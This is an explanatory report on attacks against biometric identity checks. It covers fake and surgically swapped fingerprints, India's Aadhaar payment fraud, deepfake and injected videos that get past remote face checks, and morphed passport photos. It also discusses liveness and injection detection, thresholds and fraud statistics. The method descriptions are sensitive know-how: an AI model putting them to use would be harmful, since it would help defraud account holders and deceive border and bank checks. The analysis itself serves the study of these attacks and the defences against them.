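
A copied fingerprint can make an impostor look like someone else, much as a copied virus signature can make a harmless file look like a virus. An antivirus vendor can withdraw a bad signature, but people can't replace a copied fingerprint. They also leave their prints on things they touch, and in some countries they put them on public documents.

### How a reader compares two prints

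A fingerprint reader takes a picture of the ridges on a fingertip. Software then finds the minutiae, which are the points where a ridge ends or splits in two, and lists the position and direction of each one. The system stores this list as a template. When someone later uses the reader, the software makes a new list, aligns it with the template as closely as it can, and calculates a score from the points that match.

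Two scans of the same finger never match completely, because the finger may be dry, tilted or pressed harder the second time, so the threshold has to allow for some mismatch. Suppose a template has 40 minutiae and the software requires 12 of them to match. The owner's finger might match on 30 and a stranger's on 4. A poor copy that matched on 20 would still get in. Raising the threshold to 22 would stop that copy, but it would also reject the owner whenever a bad scan matched on fewer than 22. No threshold can separate a perfect copy from the real finger, because both produce the same minutiae.

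The list also doesn't show whether the ridges were on living skin, so the fingerprint reader is vulnerable to a presentation attack, in which someone shows a biometric sensor a fake or altered trait. The early tests by Matsumoto's group, which Biggio and Roli cite, were research, but people have since used fake fingerprints for their own purposes.

### Impersonating someone and hiding from a list

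A thief who wants money from your bank account might put something over their fingertips so that the system wrongly matches them to your stored fingerprint. Someone who was deported and wants to return under another name might also cover their fingertips, but they need the opposite error, in which the system fails to match them to their own stored prints.

Raising the match threshold makes it harder to impersonate someone but easier to hide from a watchlist. Hiding is already the easier of the two, because a thief has to reproduce one particular print, while a deportee can use the print of anyone who isn't on the list or damage their own.

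Longer watchlists make it even easier to avoid a match by altering a fingerprint. Suppose the software wrongly matches 1 in 10,000 pairs of fingers from different people, and a border agency compares each traveller with 10,000 people on a list. On average, an innocent traveller would match one listed person by chance. To keep the queue moving, the agency has to set a much higher threshold for a match, so a listed person can fall below it with a smaller change to their print.

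### Japan's border checks

Japan installed fingerprint readers at 30 airports in 2007, at a cost of more than $44 million. They scanned visitors' index fingers and checked the prints against a database of international fugitives and people Japan had deported, according to Dawn's *S. Korean woman fools screening system at Japan airport*.

In July 2007 Japan deported a South Korean woman for staying illegally and barred her for five years. She returned through Aomori airport in April 2008 with a forged passport. The immigration bureau learned only in August that she was back in Nagano, where she had worked before. She told officials that a broker had supplied special tape, which she had put on her fingers before using the reader. This is the officials' account, as reported in The Japan Times' *Deportee scams biometric screener, re-enters* (2009). The newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun, quoted in Shostack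 + Friends Blog's *Biometric Fail reported* (2009), added that the tape carried somebody else's fingerprints. They could have been anyone's, as long as that person wasn't in the database.

The airport's records confirm that she went through the screening, but her word is the only evidence that the tape fooled the fingerprint reader. Every matching system sometimes misses a finger that is on its list. If that happened here, the tape would have seemed to work even if it had no effect. Japan's Justice Ministry said it would look into whether such tape could fool a reader.

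In the second case, a 27-year-old Chinese woman, whom Japan had also deported in 2007, paid for surgery that swapped fingerprints between her left and right hands. The Register's *Surgery fools Japan's fingerprint checks* (2009) puts the price at 1.3 million yen, then about £9,000. She entered Japan through Kansai Airport in December 2008 with another person's passport. Police arrested her in November 2009 over a sham marriage to a Japanese man and investigated further after noticing scars on her fingers.

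Swapping prints would defeat a system that compares each finger only with the same finger on record. A system could instead compare every finger with every stored finger, but the extra comparisons would produce more chance matches between strangers. According to Help Net Security's *Fake fingerprint fools biometric devices*, this was the first known case of biometric fraud in Japan, though police believed the practice was not that rare. In both cases the fingerprint readers failed to identify the woman, and the authorities found her months later by other means.

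### The hospital time clock in Brazil

In March 2013 police arrested a 29-year-old doctor at a hospital in Ferraz de Vasconcelos, near São Paulo. The hospital's time clock used fingerprints to stop staff from signing in for each other. Bangkok Post's *Fake fingers to fool the boss at Brazil hospital* describes Globo television footage of the doctor touching the clock with her own finger, then with two fakes, and collecting paper slips recording that her colleagues had started work.

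The clock did not detect the fraud, but somebody became suspicious and put cameras near it, according to Biometric Update's *Doctor caught red-fingered, buddy-punching absent co-workers in Brazilian hospital*. Police found six fake fingers on the doctor and soon identified three as copies of colleagues' prints.

Accounts of the scale differ. MyJoyOnline's *Fake fingers used for Brazil fraud* says that police accused her of covering for six colleagues. But Fox News, citing the Brazilian newspaper O Globo, reported that she had confessed to using the prints of 11 doctors and 20 nurses, and that staff paid the hospital's director $2,400 a month to take part. According to European Rubber Journal (2013), the wider investigation found about 300 public employees in the town who drew pay without going to work. It isn't clear how many of them relied on fake fingers, since a manager involved in the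 fraud can approve false hours without them.

Five doctors were suspended over the hospital case. The arrested doctor's lawyer said she would have lost her job if she had refused. The doctor faced a possible sentence of two to six years, but these reports date from before any trial.

The absent staff had agreed to be impersonated, so nobody had to steal their fingerprints. The scheme cheated their employer, which had only the clock to check attendance until cameras were installed.

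### Payments in India

The largest known frauds with copied fingerprints have involved India's Aadhaar-enabled Payment System (AePS). Aadhaar, the national identity system, gives each resident a number and stores their biometrics. AePS lets people withdraw money through a local agent by giving their Aadhaar number and putting a finger on the agent's reader, without a card or PIN. AePS handled 1.21 billion withdrawals worth ₹3.2 trillion in the year to March 2026, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Payment System Indicators*.

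A thief therefore needs a victim's number and fingerprint, and property records could supply both. Sale deeds often carry the parties' thumbprints, and some state governments put the deeds online. *Cyber Fraud*, a 2024 reply to parliament by India's Ministry of Finance, cites the Reserve Bank's finding that AePS frauds most often began with numbers and prints taken from other sources, mainly land and property records. Biometric Update's *Missing fingerprint liveness detection opens the door for Aadhaar spoofing attacks* describes thieves who used records from the registration department in the state of Karnataka.

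In July 2023 the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs Aadhaar, said nobody had reported any cloning of Aadhaar data. That can be true even if thieves made many fake fingers, because they didn't need to break into UIDAI's database.

In February 2026, police from Aligarh, in Uttar Pradesh, arrested a man they accused of leading one such gang. They found 689 copied fingerprints and two biometric readers, and said he had taken about ₹3.5 million (roughly $40,000) from victims, according to ETV Bharat (February 2026). The prints and Aadhaar numbers came from sale deeds on a government website. One victim had lost ₹580,000 between September 2022 and March 2023. The police had already charged seven other people and suspected that the total fraud exceeded ₹500 million, Live Hindustan (2026) reported. That estimate is so far above ₹3.5 million that it needs more support than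 a police statement.

The suspect had allegedly operated as a banking agent himself. He could use a fake fingerprint on his own fingerprint reader and transfer the victim's balance to his agent's account. No customer or clerk would be watching, so the fake only had to work on the reader and didn't need to look real.

### How many frauds have there been?

India has published several official counts of AePS fraud. *Aadhaar-enabled Payment System* (Ministry of Finance, 2023) gives the number of complaints that the Reserve Bank's ombudsman received. *Biometric Cloning for Financial Fraud* (Ministry of Home Affairs, 2024) gives the number of incidents that citizens reported on the national cybercrime website, and *Rise in Digital Payment Frauds* (Ministry of Finance, 2026) gives the number of frauds that banks reported.

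| Type of report | Period | Number | Sum involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the ombudsman | 12 November 2021 to March 2022 | 293 | Not given |
| Complaints to the ombudsman | April 2022 to March 2023 | 1,829 | Not given |
| Incidents reported by citizens | Up to July 2024 | About 29,000 | Not given |
| Frauds reported by banks | April 2024 to March 2025 | 366 | ₹3.2 million |
| Frauds reported by banks | April 2025 to March 2026 | 3,319 | ₹21.9 million |

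The first period is less than five months long, but complaints to the ombudsman rose even when counted by month, from about 64 to about 152. Some of the increase may reflect people learning about a scheme that had only just begun.

The ninefold rise in the banks' figures is harder to interpret. Over the same two years, the total number of digital payment frauds that banks reported fell from 144,855 to 5,997. Since the Reserve Bank changed the rules in July 2024, banks report a payment only if they conclude that someone defrauded the bank. A payment may not count if a swindler talked the customer into sending it, whereas a fake finger deceives the bank's own check. This could explain why AePS and other Aadhaar frauds made up 55% of the reported cases in the second year, but only 6% of the money. The average case involved about ₹6,600.

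None of these counts covers only fraud with fake fingers. The banks' category includes other frauds involving Aadhaar, and a dishonest agent can cheat a customer who presents a real finger. India's crime records bureau keeps no separate figures on biometric cloning. However, Biometric Update's *India envisages additional measures against growing Aadhaar-enabled payments fraud* reports that the Home Ministry told a parliamentary committee that criminals were using artificial fingers to withdraw money.

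Another Home Ministry figure suggests a much larger problem. Scroll's *11% of cyber financial frauds done through Aadhaar-enabled payment in 2023* also reports that a national helpline received 1.31 million complaints of financial cybercrime that year. Eleven per cent of those would be about 144,000, five times the ministry's count of 29,000 incidents up to July 2024, so the two figures must have been counted on different bases.

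All of these totals are small compared with the number of withdrawals. The banks' 3,319 cases amount to about one for every 365,000 withdrawals in the same year. An official had earlier estimated fraud at about 0.005%, according to Biometric Update's *Better security for Aadhaar fingerprint authentication in place*. If that meant the share of withdrawals, it would mean about 55,000 frauds in a year with 1.1 billion withdrawals.

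### Fakes that create new identities

Two cases from 2026 used copied prints for something other than emptying an account. In April, police in Rajasthan raided an illegal Aadhaar centre and arrested a man who was allegedly creating Aadhaar cards from false biometric data. He had used fake fingerprints to log in as two other people with operator accounts, and had shown paper copies of eyes to an iris scanner, according to Godha (2026), in *Rajasthan ATS Busts Aadhaar Fraud Racket Using Fake Biometrics, Mastermind Arrested*. (In a case in Gujarat reported the same month, NDTV's *Gemini To Meta* describes a gang that allegedly used faked face videos to take over victims' Aadhaar accounts.)

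In December 2026 Amar Ujala reported the arrest of three people in Rampur, Uttar Pradesh. Police said the three had copied identity cards and fingerprints to open bank accounts in other people's names in six states, and that criminals then used the accounts for online fraud.

These are police allegations, but such uses could do more lasting damage than a single theft. A victim can notice a missing ₹6,600 and complain, but someone with a bank account in their name that they don't know about may learn of it only when the police trace stolen money there. A false Aadhaar record is worse, because later checks will compare people with a template that was wrong from the start.

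### Can a reader tell a living finger from a copy?

A liveness check tests whether a biometric sample comes from a living person who is present. Some fingerprint readers do this by measuring physical properties of skin. Others use software that looks for small differences between pictures of real fingers and copies.

India chose the second approach. A good copy produces much the same list of minutiae as the real finger, so the list is no use for detecting fakes. UIDAI therefore began to require an image of the finger as well, and trained software to judge whether the finger was real. The check took effect on 28 February 2023, though a few organisations had extra time. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (2023) told parliament in *New Security Mechanism for Aadhaar Based Fingerprint Authentication* that the check would detect and stop any attempt to use a fake finger.

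The ministry gave no test results to support such an absolute claim. UIDAI later declined to answer questions about its anti-fraud work, citing confidentiality, according to Biometric Update's *UIDAI refuses disclosure on liveness project*. The best available evidence is a newspaper report summarised in Biometric Update's *India pushes liveness detection to biometric devices to cut payments fraud*. According to that report, refund claims had fallen before the rollout was complete, but a smaller amount of fraud continued.

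That is consistent with a useful but imperfect check. The thefts from the Aligarh victim also stopped on 13 March 2023, two weeks after the check took effect, although the victim may have noticed or run out of money. If the police are right about Rajasthan and Rampur, some fakes still worked in 2026, but the reports don't identify the readers or software involved.

A liveness check that learns from examples may reject every kind of fake in its training data but accept a new kind, just as a spam filter trained without examples of "v1agra" may miss it. A single detection rate can hide this weakness, so a useful test reports results separately for fakes made of known and unknown materials. Biggio and Roli recommend that designers simulate new attacks before releasing a system, instead of waiting for criminals to reveal them.

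Attackers can also try more than once. If a check catches 95% of attempts with a particular fake, and each attempt is independent, a thief needs 20 tries on average to get through. At a border or a bank, somebody would probably notice the repeated attempts. A thief who has possession of the reader can keep trying in private unless the system limits attempts.

A perfect liveness check might have stopped the tape at Aomori and the fake fingers in Brazil, but it would not have stopped the woman with swapped fingerprints, because her fingers were alive and her own.

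### Protecting payments when a copy works

In an injection attack, a thief bypasses the sensor and feeds a stored fingerprint image into the system's data stream. Examining the skin can't prevent this, so India has moved to readers that encrypt and sign each scan inside a protected part of the device, where other software can't insert an image. UIDAI's *Upgrade of existing L0 fingerprint Authentication Registered Device* (2022) sets out the requirement, and UIDAI now says the change is complete.

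Other measures limit the loss when a fake succeeds. Customers can withdraw at most ₹50,000 a month through AePS, and banks are supposed to let them switch the service off. Residents can also lock their biometrics so nobody can use them, which is the nearest thing to cancelling a stolen fingerprint. But they have to know about the lock and remember to unlock their biometrics when they need cash.

The government has also asked states to protect the land records on their websites. This can stop criminals from stealing more prints, but it can't recover those they have already downloaded. Since many of the thefts depended on a cooperative or fraudulent agent, the Reserve Bank of India (2025) issued stricter rules for admitting and monitoring agents, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

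### The cost to genuine customers

Each additional check rejects some genuine users. With a liveness check, a customer has to pass both a fingerprint match and a test that the finger is alive.

If India's check wrongly rejected 1% of living fingers, it would block about 12 million of the 1.21 billion withdrawals made each year. If 1 attempt in 100,000 involved a fake, there would be about 12,000 fakes a year, and the check would stop about 11,500 of them if it caught 95%. Only about one rejection in a thousand would then involve a fake. The arithmetic is the same as for Axelsson's intrusion detector.

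Most of those 12 million customers could try again. If each attempt were independent, only 1 in 10,000 would fail twice. But the system tends to reject the same people repeatedly, such as labourers with worn ridges, who may fail however often they try. Someone who relies on AePS to withdraw money may go home without cash after a false rejection. The system can offer these customers an iris or face check instead, but then it has to protect that check from impostors too.

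## How have faked faces and voices passed remote identity checks?

A face check also has to keep out impostors, but whoever runs it often has less control over the equipment. India's payment agents use registered fingerprint readers that sign each scan, but a bank that opens accounts online usually gets its pictures from the applicant's own phone or computer, which a dishonest applicant can tamper with.

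### The steps of a remote check

When the Dutch bank ABN AMRO first let people sign up by smartphone, it asked for a photo of their identity card or passport, a selfie and a payment of €0.01, according to Biometric Update's *ABN Amro banking customers can confirm ID with a selfie*. Many checks now ask for a short video, which gives the software more to examine. A full check has four steps, and an attacker can interfere with each of them:

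| Step | Purpose | How an attacker can interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Document | To establish whose account it will be | Forge the document or alter its photo |
| Selfie or video | To record the applicant's face | Hold a photo, screen or mask up to the camera (presentation attack), or send other pictures in place of the camera's (injection attack) |
| Liveness check | To confirm that a living person is present | Use a fake that moves, or one without the flaws the check looks for |
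| Match | To confirm that the face belongs to the document's owner | Make the face resemble the document's photo, or the photo resemble the face |

Suppose the software scores how alike two faces are from 0 to 100 and requires at least 70. A thief's own face might score 15 against the photo in a stolen passport, while a picture of the passport's owner from social media might score 95. The picture passes the match, so only the liveness check can stop the thief. A liveness check alone would also fail, because it would accept the thief's own face.

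iProov (2026), a company that sells liveness checks, also warns of replay attacks, in which someone reuses a recording of a genuine check. The person in the recording is the right one and was alive at the time, but isn't there now.

### Why a liveness check can miss an injected video

Some liveness checks look for the traces a fake leaves when a camera films it. A printed photo is flat and has edges. A phone screen reflects light and may show a faint pattern of pixels. An injected video never passes through the camera, so it has none of these traces. If it started as a genuine recording of the victim, nearly everything in it looks like a living face.

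Other checks ask the person to move, for example to nod, shake their head, blink and open their mouth in a random order. These four movements have 24 possible orders, so a single prepared video has a 1 in 24 chance of showing the right one. If the check allows three attempts, the attacker's chance rises to about 12%.

Random instructions don't help against software that puts another face over the attacker's own in real time, because the false face moves as the attacker follows the instructions. The false face is one kind of deepfake, a realistic fake picture, video or recording of a person made with AI.

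### False tax invoices in Shanghai

In 2021, prosecutors in Shanghai described an early injection attack. They had charged two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, over a scheme that had been running since 2018. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, citing the Xinhua Daily Telegraph, reports that the group bought personal information and high-definition photographs on an online black market and used them to get past the face check on a government-run platform, so that a shell company could issue false tax invoices to its clients.

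The group turned the photographs into videos of faces that nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. During the check, the phone's camera stayed off and the system received a prepared video. "The system accepted that I was in front of the camera," one suspect said.

The invoices totalled 500 million yuan ($76.2 million), while The Star's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* (2021) puts the group's own gains only at "millions of yuan". Both reports concern a prosecution, so their description of the method comes from prosecutors and a suspect.

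It is often harder to tell whether anyone faked a face. Caixin's *The Heated Fight Against Facial Recognition Scams* (2022) reports that a Beijing bank customer named Li lost 430,000 yuan (about $60,000) within minutes in June 2021, although the bank was supposed to verify the transfer by facial recognition. A caller posing as a police officer had persuaded her to move the money to a new account, which the scammers then emptied. They may have faked her face or tricked her into showing it to the camera.

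### Laundering and theft in Vietnam

In Vietnam, anyone sending 10 million dong (about $390) or more by phone has to pass a face check. The rule is meant to ensure that the person using an account is its owner. This is an obstacle for money launderers, who often pay other people to open accounts for them.

On 30 May 2025 police in Thai Binh province announced charges against 21 people over a gambling website and the laundering of its proceeds, according to VOV's *First AI-driven gambling ring worth over VND1 trillion busted in Vietnam*. The alleged leader, who was in Taiwan, controlled bank accounts in Vietnam that people had been hired to open. VietnamPlus' *Police dismantle large-scale gambling ring using AI for money laundering* reports that the group passed face checks with AI-generated videos of the account holders. Police froze more than 500 accounts and estimated that the group had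 laundered over 1 trillion dong ($39.2 million) between September 2024 and April 2025.

The group would have needed more than 100,000 transfers, or over 400 a day for eight months, to move 1 trillion dong while keeping each transfer below the limit that triggers a face check.

Police in Ninh Binh province announced a similar case, in which they arrested 14 people, froze a thousand accounts and again estimated that 1 trillion dong had been laundered. They said the leader, a 46-year-old from Hanoi, had paid local people to open accounts and record 30-second videos of their faces, then used the videos to make AI versions of the faces. Biometric Update's *Vietnam police catch ring using biometric face spoof to launder $39M* calls this the first recorded case of its kind in Vietnam, but Thai Binh's police said the same of theirs. The two groups may have been connected, though the reported leaders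 and numbers of suspects differ.

The account holders in both cases had cooperated for money, like the Brazilian hospital staff with the copied fingerprints. In a case more serious for ordinary customers, sixteen people in Hanoi lost more than 14 billion dong (about $530,000) in a short time. Police traced some of the devices used in the thefts to a group that sold phones and other equipment with software to bypass banks' face checks.

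The group sold its tool for about 3.2 million dong ($120) per device. Police raided the group on 27 March 2026 and charged suspects on 22 April with making or trading tools for illegal use, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Xóa đường dây mua bán phần mềm*. Other sellers asked for about 20 million dong. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Ngăn lừa đảo thời AI* explains that when the bank asks for a live scan, such a tool blocks the real camera and sends a stored portrait of the account's owner instead.

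The trade extends well beyond Vietnam. In a two-month investigation in 2026, MIT Technology Review found 22 public Telegram channels and groups advertising stolen biometric data or tools for defeating identity checks, according to CafeF's *Sinh trắc học không còn an toàn*. The advertisements, which named banks and cryptocurrency exchanges as targets, are evidence of a market but don't establish that the tools work.

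The same investigation describes a worker at a laundering centre in Cambodia who opened a Vietnamese banking app for an account belonging to a man of about 30. When the app asked for a live video, the worker held up a still picture of a woman who looked nothing like him. After 90 seconds the app let the worker in. A working face match would have rejected the picture, so either the app's check was extremely weak or the worker's tool had replaced the picture before the bank received it.

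### Blinking videos in Gujarat

Showing a fake to a real camera can still work. In April 2026, police in Gujarat, India, arrested four people and accused them of using AI to make videos of victims' faces blinking. NDTV reports that the group played the videos on screens during official identity checks. This was a presentation attack because the camera filmed the screen, so the liveness check should have had a chance to detect it.

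The suspects allegedly used the checks to change the mobile numbers in victims' Aadhaar records, so the victims' one-time passwords went to the suspects' phones. This gave the suspects access to a government service that stores people's official documents, and they opened bank accounts and took out loans in the victims' names. One successful check could therefore lead to several frauds, without the group having to pass the face checks of the institutions it defrauded.

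The four were in custody when NDTV reported the case, and police were looking for accomplices. The claims against them are allegations. NDTV does not report the total losses or the number of failed attempts, so it is impossible to tell how reliably the videos worked.

### A live face swap in Spain

A man in Murcia, Spain, allegedly changed his face during live video calls with a company that issues electronic certificates, which let people sign documents digitally. Police said he made 38 attempts, using the identities of more than 30 real people, to get digital signatures for later frauds.

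He held a forged identity card up to the webcam while AI software altered his face on screen to match the card's photo. Because the software altered the video after the camera had filmed his real face, a check that looked only for signs of a mask or a printed face would have missed the change.

During one call the software lagged and the false face disappeared for about a second. The company's security staff saw the man's real face, according to Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA*. The company had already reported a series of suspicious requests. Investigators traced the suspect's messages and payments to more than 320 phone lines, most of them registered under stolen identities, and arrested him on suspicion of forging official documents.

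Police have not said how many of the 38 attempts succeeded, according to Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster’s cover* (2026). The fault is a poor basis for a defence because it exposed only one of the 38, and a faster computer might have avoided it.

### The accounts at ABN AMRO

The ABN AMRO case is stronger evidence because it ended in a conviction. In June 2026 an Amsterdam court found a 34-year-old man guilty of opening 47 accounts in other people's names (prosecutors had alleged 46). It sentenced him to two and a half years in prison, with six months suspended, and ordered him to pay the bank more than €13,000.

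The man used real identity documents, some of which he got by advertising a flat in Amsterdam and asking would-be tenants for copies. Other victims' photos came from social media or an earlier data leak. Security.NL's *Man krijgt celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* reports that some of his selfies combined his own face with the one on the document. In other applications he altered the document's photo instead. (Criminals have used the same kind of blending to get a genuine passport that two people can use.)

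A blended selfie can pass the check while still looking partly like the thief. In the earlier example, the thief's own face scored 15 and the software required 70, so a blend that scored 75 would get through. Raising the threshold above 75 would stop that blend but would also reject more genuine users.

One application used a woman's identity document with a selfie of a man. The bank opened the account anyway and discovered the mismatch only after an internal warning in May 2025, according to Security.NL's *OM eist celstraf voor omzeilen van ID-scan en verificatiemethodes van bank*. The resulting investigation uncovered the other accounts. Fraudsters had used some of them in scams where callers pretended to work for the victim's bank.

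The man told the court that he had thought he was making AI videos for TikTok at home, and that someone else had created the images by controlling his computer remotely, according to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026). He said he had learned of the crimes only in late September 2025, and that the files on his phone dated from after then. On 31 March 2026, instead of giving its verdict as scheduled, the court ordered prosecutors to find out when and how the files had reached the phone, Security.NL's *Rechtbank wil extra onderzoek naar oplichting van bank met deepfake-technologie* reports.

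In its final judgment, the court noted that the face shape, hair and beard in the false photos matched the man's, and that the backgrounds showed places where he had stayed in three countries. Police had also found 39 identity documents and photos of bank cards on his phone. The court concluded that the bank's system had accepted the manipulated photos as correct.

Prosecutors said the man had "injected" false biometric data, and they mentioned false videos as well as photos. But iProov noted in April 2026 that public reports did not specify how the selfies reached the bank. If the sign-up process let applicants upload a picture, he wouldn't have needed to interfere with a camera.

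A similar group in Hong Kong made 44 applications with 21 stolen identity cards, and about 30 (roughly 68%) succeeded, according to Brightside's *Deepfake Bank Fraud*. Police arrested eight people in April 2025. This is one of the few cases with figures for both attempts and successes. However, Brightside sells training against phone scams and is repeating other people's reports, and a group that police caught may not be typical.

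### Voices on the telephone

Some banks identify callers by voice. Their software measures features such as pitch and how the caller forms sounds, then compares them with an earlier recording of the customer. The bank receives only sound, so it can't easily tell whether the voice comes from a person, a loudspeaker or a computer connected to the call. The phone line also removes some of the fine detail that might reveal a synthetic voice.

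Journalists have got past banks' voice checks on accounts they controlled, first with a person imitating the account holder and later with an AI copy of the holder's voice. These tests show that deployed systems were vulnerable. There seems to be no well-documented case of a thief emptying an account by getting a fake voice past an automated check. Thieves may have had easier ways into accounts, and a bank that accepted a fake voice might record the theft as a stolen password.

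In many better-known frauds, a fake voice or face persuades an employee to send money, for example by imitating the employee's boss. Those frauds are excluded here because they didn't attack a biometric system. The employee thought they recognised the person, and no software compared the voice or face with a stored record. The Spanish case is borderline because staff watched the calls, but it is included because the purpose of the calls was to compare a face with an identity document.

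### How common are the attempts?

Companies that sell identity checks publish most of the statistics on deepfakes. Brightside cites their estimate that deepfakes make up about one in five biometric fraud attempts, and warns that these companies have a commercial reason to make the threat look large. The companies' methods also differ too much for their figures to be comparable.

"One in five attempts" may also make deepfakes sound more common than they are. If 1% of applications are fraud attempts and a fifth of those use deepfakes, deepfakes account for 1 application in 500. The one-in-five figure also doesn't show how many deepfake attempts succeeded.

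Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Suppose attackers send a company 1,000 fakes every year. Its software detects 400 in the first year, and better software detects 800 in the second. The company will report that deepfake attacks doubled, although attackers sent the same number and fewer fakes got through. One persistent attacker can also inflate the count. The man in Murcia would count as 38 attempts.

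Figures from other sources usually measure something broader than how often fake faces pass identity checks. Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification* cites an Interpol report that AI played a part in 55% of reported cybercrime in Africa in 2025, and that deepfake incidents there rose sevenfold between the second and fourth quarters of 2024. It also cites a survey in which 12% of US fraud victims had noticed a deepfake or other AI being used. The survey probably misses many cases in which a fake face passed an identity check, because someone whose identity a criminal used to open an account never sees the fake.

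Face checks can reduce fraud even if some fakes pass. After Vietnam introduced biometric checks for digital banking, the number of fraudulent accounts fell by 72%, according to Biometric Update's article on the Ninh Binh case. The article doesn't separate the effect of the face checks from that of other measures.

### Detecting injected pictures

Injection detection checks where a picture came from, as well as what it shows. An app can look for signs that someone has altered the phone's operating system or replaced its camera feed. If the hardware supports it, the camera can sign each picture, as India's fingerprint readers do, and the bank can then reject any picture without a valid signature. Software can also search the picture for traces of editing.

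Each method has a weakness. An attacker who controls the phone can try to hide the changes from the app, and a check through a web browser usually reveals less about the device than an app does. A valid signature would show that a particular camera took the picture, but the camera could have been pointed at a screen, so a bank still needs the ordinary liveness check.

Vietnam now requires several of these measures. Since 1 March 2026, banking apps have had to shut down if they detect a modified operating system, a simulated phone or tampering with the app. Since 1 July, banks have also had to detect deepfakes and three-dimensional masks, according to Biometric Update's *Vietnam nears universal digital ID as biometric fraud controls tighten*. The first rule will lock out customers who modified their phones for harmless reasons.

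Buyers of these systems need to know which attacks a test covered. The standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers presentation attacks, such as printed photos and pictures on a screen. Laboratories such as iBeta, in Colorado, test products against it, and Vietnam requires providers of online banking to meet the standard. A product can pass these tests and still accept an injected video, because the testers hold their fakes up to a working camera.

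Standards for injection are newer. Brightside reports that NIST's 2025 digital identity guidelines made injection detection an objective for checks that require greater certainty, and that European standards now define how to measure it. On 21 September 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security announced RIVR-2, a programme with new tests involving deepfakes. Independent tests of this kind could show how many attacks were made and how many got through, which the sellers' statistics don't.

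If a system rejects all 300 injected videos in a laboratory test, it could still be accepting as many as 1% of such fakes, since a system with that error rate has about a 5% chance of rejecting 300 in a row. As with fingerprints, a new kind of fake may also get through.

In October 2026, Triệu Mạnh Tùng, deputy head of Vietnam's national police department for cybercrime, told a banking conference that criminals were still getting past the face checks of many banks. On many systems they needed only to insert a still picture or a short video, according to Kenh14's *Sinh trắc học của nhiều ngân hàng vẫn bị qua mặt*. A still picture is one of the simplest fakes, so those banks either had no effective injection detection or used a kind that criminals already knew how to avoid.

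Tùng also described criminals hiring people, and sometimes holding them captive, to pass the face checks in person. No detector of fakes can stop this method.

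## How can one passport photograph match two people?

The man convicted of defrauding ABN AMRO blended his own face with the faces on other people's documents. Two people who cooperate can get such a blend, called a morph, into a real passport. One applies with the morph as the photograph, and the other travels on the passport. The morph deceives the official who accepts the photograph. The government then makes the passport with a genuine chip and security features, so examining it for signs of forgery reveals nothing.

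*Arc2Morph* (2026), a paper on a new morphing method, gives two conditions for success. The morph has to be free of visible flaws and look enough like the applicant to satisfy the official. Face recognition software also has to match it to both people.

### Why a blend can match both faces

Suppose the software at a border gate scores how alike two faces are from 0 to 1, and the gate opens at 0.6 or above. Two people score 0.3 against each other, so neither could get through with the other's ordinary passport. A morph of the two might score 0.7 against each of them, so a passport with the morph as its photograph would open the gate for both.

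It may seem odd that a picture can be so close to two faces that are so far apart. Modern software turns each face into a list of numbers, often 512 of them, which works like an arrow pointing in some direction. A common way to score two faces is to take the cosine of the angle θ between their arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. An arrow halfway between the two people's arrows is only half the angle from each:

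$$\cos\frac{\theta}{2}=\sqrt{\frac{1+\cos\theta}{2}}=\sqrt{\frac{1+0.3}{2}}\approx 0.81$$

Real morphs score lower than this, partly because blending two pictures doesn't put the arrow exactly halfway. The gate also takes a new photo, which never quite matches the one used for the blend. If those two photos of the same person score 0.87 against each other, the new photo's score against a perfect halfway blend falls to roughly 0.87 × 0.81 = 0.70.

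As with the blended selfies at ABN AMRO, a threshold high enough to stop the morph would also reject some genuine people, such as travellers whose faces have changed over ten years.

Better software can make the problem worse. Busch (2025) calls this the "morphing attack paradox" in *Challenges for Automated Face Recognition Systems*. Border agencies choose a threshold that very few pairs of strangers reach, for example 1 in 10,000. More accurate software gives strangers lower scores, so the agency can lower the threshold, perhaps to 0.4, and reject fewer genuine travellers. But the morph still scores 0.7, so it now passes easily.

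### The magic passport

*The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) introduced the idea to the research literature. Its abstract describes a wanted criminal who wants to take a flight but would be arrested if he used his own passport, so he asks a friend for help. According to the University of Bologna's *Face Morphing*, the group was the first to show that automatic face recognition is very sensitive to blended images.

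*Facial morphing* (2019), a white paper, describes an earlier, real case. In 2013, the German Federal Police discovered a British passport with a morph of the owner and an impostor stuck over the original photo. An examiner could detect this forgery from the extra layer. But by 2019, at least four European countries had reported genuine passports issued with morphs.

In September 2018 a German activist group, the Peng! Collective, announced that it had obtained a passport with a photograph that blended two faces. Half came from the applicant, who used the pseudonym Billie Hoffmann, and half from Federica Mogherini, then the European Union's foreign policy chief. "Officials didn't mention fraud at any point," Hoffmann told Vice. The passport was part of a campaign encouraging people to protest surveillance by filling government databases with misinformation.

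This test of a real passport office showed that a morph could meet the first of the two conditions, but not that a border gate would have let Mogherini through.

### The Slovenian passports

The best-documented criminal case meets both conditions. According to Busch, Matjaž Torkar of the Slovenian police reported in September 2021 more than 40 morphing cases in the previous 12 months. The users were Albanian citizens who travelled on Slovenian passports through Vienna and Warsaw to Canada, where they wanted to claim refugee status.

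Torkar explained at a NIST conference the following year that a criminal group started with its customers and then looked for Slovenian citizens who resembled them (NIST, *Q and A Log Day3*, 2022). Each customer paid between €15,000 and €30,000, according to Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics, but measures are improving* (2022). If 40 customers paid, the group took in between €600,000 and €1.2 million.

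Several passengers on one flight had got through automatic gates with these passports before a Polish border guard caught one of them. In his slides, Busch instead credits the airport police in Ljubljana with detecting the cases. Both accounts could be true if the Polish discovery led the Slovenian police to the rest. Morph detection software played no part in either account.

Slovenian passports also hold fingerprints. Investigators obtained two of the passports and found that the prints on the chips matched the Slovenian owners, which helped to prosecute one of them. An owner whose prints are on the chip would struggle to claim that a stranger applied in their name. The prints could also have exposed the travellers, because blending two faces in a photograph doesn't change the fingerprints on the chip. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, recommend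 comparing the traveller's fingerprints with those in the passport, if it contains any, when staff suspect a morph.

### Do trained staff notice?

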